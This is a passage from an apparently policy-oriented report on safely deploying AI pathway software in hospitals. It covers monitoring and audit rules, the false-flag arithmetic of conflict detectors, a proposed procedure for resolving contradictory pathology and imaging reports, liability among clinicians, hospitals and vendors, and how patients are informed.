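| Silent running | CHAI | Review 300 cases and recheck each after six weeks |
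| Version control | ACR | Include instructions, guideline editions and data connections |
| Audit | Joint Commission and CHAI; ACR | Check 50 random cases a month against the chart |
| Stop rule | ACR, with examples for children only | Pause after two serious errors in 50 cases |

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology, adds a step to assess whether the product is worth having. For pathway software, that assessment should include the time staff spend on audits and false warnings, which a vendor's estimate of hours saved may leave out.

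### Why most warnings may be false

Suppose 5 percent of cases contain a real conflict between sources, and the software's conflict detector has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. It then flags 90 percent of the cases with a conflict and 10 percent of the cases without one. Among 1,000 cases, the detector correctly flags 45 of the 50 with a conflict and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 without one.

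P(real conflict given a flag) = 45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

Only about a third of the flags point to real conflicts, so staff may learn to ignore them. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes how staff can come to treat a model's output as noise even though the algorithm hasn't failed. If staff dismissed half of all flags without looking, they would miss about 22 of the 45 real conflicts that the detector flagged, in addition to the five it didn't flag.

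The same detector would be much more useful in a valve clinic. The table uses the lowest and highest disagreement rates from the breast biopsy and aortic stenosis studies discussed earlier.

| Patients | Share with a real conflict | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsy, lowest rate | 1.2% | 10% |
| Breast biopsy, highest rate | 5.3% | 33% |
| Aortic stenosis classed as severe, lowest rate | 15% | 61% |
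| Aortic stenosis classed as severe, highest rate | 40% | 86% |

Where conflicts are rare, reducing false flags increases the share of flags that are real far more than finding the last few real conflicts does. In the original example, raising specificity to 98 percent would make 70 percent of the flags real, compared with 34 percent if sensitivity were raised to 98 percent instead.

A hospital that discusses 1,000 patients a year would get about 140 flags, or fewer than three a week. One trained coordinator could check them all before the meetings. If every flag instead appears on every doctor's screen, the doctors will probably start clicking them away.

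### A procedure for source conflicts

ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) describes a case that speakers at a cancer conference used to discuss AI. The first pathology report on a 34-year-old Vietnamese woman with rectal cancer described her tumor's DNA mismatch repair as working, but a revised report described it as deficient. Tumors with this deficiency often respond to immunotherapy, so the revision reopened the choice of treatment. The speakers considered transfer to a cancer hospital, local surgery, chemotherapy and immunotherapy.

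Published guidance covers only parts of what a hospital should do when reports from different departments contradict each other. *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026) reports on a guideline by Dintzis, Evans and colleagues that recommends structured, documented and timely case reviews for pathology groups. Neither the Joint Commission guidance nor ACR's text has a procedure for contradictions between departments, so the procedure below is a proposal.

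When the software flags a conflict between two documents, it should notify the coordinator and the treating doctor the same day, naming the documents and the decision that depends on them. The coordinator then checks the patient's identity, the side of the body and the specimen number, and looks in the issuing department's system for a newer version of either document. These checks require little medical judgment and should resolve many false flags.

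If the conflict is real, a specialist decides which finding to rely on. The treating doctor or the board still decides on the treatment.

| Conflict | Who rules on the finding | Treatment meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Original and amended pathology reports | The pathologist who signed the amendment | Hold any treatment that depends on the result |
| Document may belong to another patient | The department that issued it | Disregard the document, and warn the other patient's doctor |
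| Two readings of one scan | Another radiologist, who reads it without seeing either report | Hold surgery that depends on the reading |
| Suspicious scan, benign biopsy | Radiologist and pathologist together | Do not rule out cancer; arrange another biopsy |
| Primary tumor and metastasis differ | The pathologist confirms both results | Hold the choice of drug until the oncologist has considered both |
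| Valve area and gradient disagree | A cardiologist who specializes in heart imaging | Book the next test, and keep the patient's place on the waiting list |

Treatment should wait only if it depends on the disputed finding and doctors can't easily reverse it. In the HER2 case, the woman could still have her other scans and meet the surgeon while the pathologist looked for the FISH result. Every hold needs a deadline, perhaps two working days for a missing document and a fixed date for a repeat test. If waiting is dangerous, as it can be in severe aortic stenosis, the treating doctor and a second senior doctor should be able to proceed with treatment, and they should record their reasons.

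The ruling should go into the patient's record, with the specialist's name, the date, both documents and the reason. If the coordinator corrects only the software's summary, the conflict will return the next time the software runs. The issuing department should mark the old report as superseded and tell everyone who received it. Nobody will correct every clinic letter that repeats the old result, so the software has to give the ruling priority over earlier text, however often that text appears.

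Once a specialist has ruled on a warning, the software can show the ruling in its place. But a new test or amendment should automatically reopen the question, because the specialist may have been wrong or the disease may have changed. Otherwise, one mistaken ruling could suppress every later warning about that result.

Hospitals should also record conflicts they catch in time. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy center at Duke University, gives a common definition of a patient safety event that includes omissions with the potential to cause harm. A missed HER2 amendment would therefore count even if a pathologist noticed it before treatment began. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend using the hospital's existing incident system and, where appropriate, sending details without names to an outside safety organization. Several similar incident reports might show, for example, that amended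 pathology reports never reach the software.

### Who is responsible

Medical societies tend to stress the clinician's responsibility. In February, CAP told a US House subcommittee that "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses," according to CAP Today (2026). *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice*, in The ASCO Post, reports that ESMO's president, Fabrice André, said the guidance upholds clinical responsibility. This position makes sense because the signing doctor knows the patient and can reject the advice, and a doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to check it.

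One doctor often can't check everything behind a recommendation. The American College of Radiology (ACR) recommends that only physicians who could do the same work without AI, and can judge whether the output is right, use an AI product. A radiologist meets this standard for software that marks a lump on a scan, but probably no single doctor meets it for a recommendation based on a scan, a pathology slide and a genetic test. A hospital could still satisfy the standard by having each specialist sign off on one part and the treating doctor sign off on the final choice.

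ACR places liability on both the practice and the physician who uses the product. The hospital's share should be substantial, because it chooses the software, connects it to the records and decides how much time doctors have. It shouldn't blame a doctor who is allowed five minutes per patient for missing an error that would have taken an hour to find.

Courts may also consider published guidance, although the ACR says its texts don't set a legal standard of care. It cites a 2013 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat an ACR standard as a national rule, and a 2003 concurring opinion in Arizona that called such guidelines useful for determining what duty a doctor owes a patient. A hospital that departs from the guidance should therefore record its reasons.

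The argument for holding the supplier responsible is that it knows how it built the product and can correct a fault for every customer. A supplier can fairly reply that it doesn't control the quality of a hospital's records. The contract should specify what each party is responsible for. The *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* from the US law firm Epstein Becker Green suggests liability limits that reflect the clinical risk, deadlines for reporting a drop in performance, and a right for the customer to approve significant changes to the algorithm. CHAI acknowledges that small health centers have little negotiating power, so they may need to buy jointly to get such terms.

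Responsibility is hardest to assign when several suppliers' components interact. In the HER2 case, one company's laboratory system might send only the first version of each report. Another company's LLM might correctly read "equivocal", but a third company's form might then record it as "no". Each supplier could show that its component worked as specified, and the doctor who signed the plan would be the easiest person to blame.

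The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), from the US health industry council HSCC, covers the risks, mainly in cybersecurity, of relying on outside AI suppliers. A hospital should require one supplier to take responsibility for clinical errors across the whole chain of components, or take on that responsibility itself and budget for it. Each supplier should give notice of changes and provide its logs after an incident. Someone must also test the full chain whenever a component changes.

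### What patients are told

The Joint Commission and CHAI say that hospitals should, when appropriate, notify patients if AI directly affects their care and explain how it may use their data, and should obtain consent where relevant. This leaves much to the hospital's judgment, because it is unclear whether a summary of old reports directly affects care. In pathway software, such a summary should count as directly affecting care, because an omission from it can change the treatment.

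Patients should be told when software helped prepare their case or proposed a treatment, though some doctors may object that patients don't expect to hear about every program a hospital uses and that another notice would only add paperwork. A short explanation from the treating doctor would be enough in most cases, and a general notice on the hospital's website is a poor substitute for it. The doctor should also name the person who checked the software's output and tell the patient how to ask questions.

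When a patient's results conflict, whether a person or the software noticed, the doctor should explain which results disagree, what will settle the matter, how long that should take and which treatment will be postponed. The patient may even be able to resolve the conflict. For example, GPT-4o falsely assumed that a sarcoma patient had already had surgery, which the patient could have corrected at once.

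Doctors should have this conversation before the software's output appears in an online patient portal. ACR warns that misclassified AI results in a portal could cause anxiety or lead people to act inappropriately. It also advises against permanently storing AI output that a qualified physician hasn't incorporated into a report. If an error has already affected treatment, the doctor should tell the patient what went wrong and what can still be done, even if the hospital and its suppliers haven't agreed on who is responsible.
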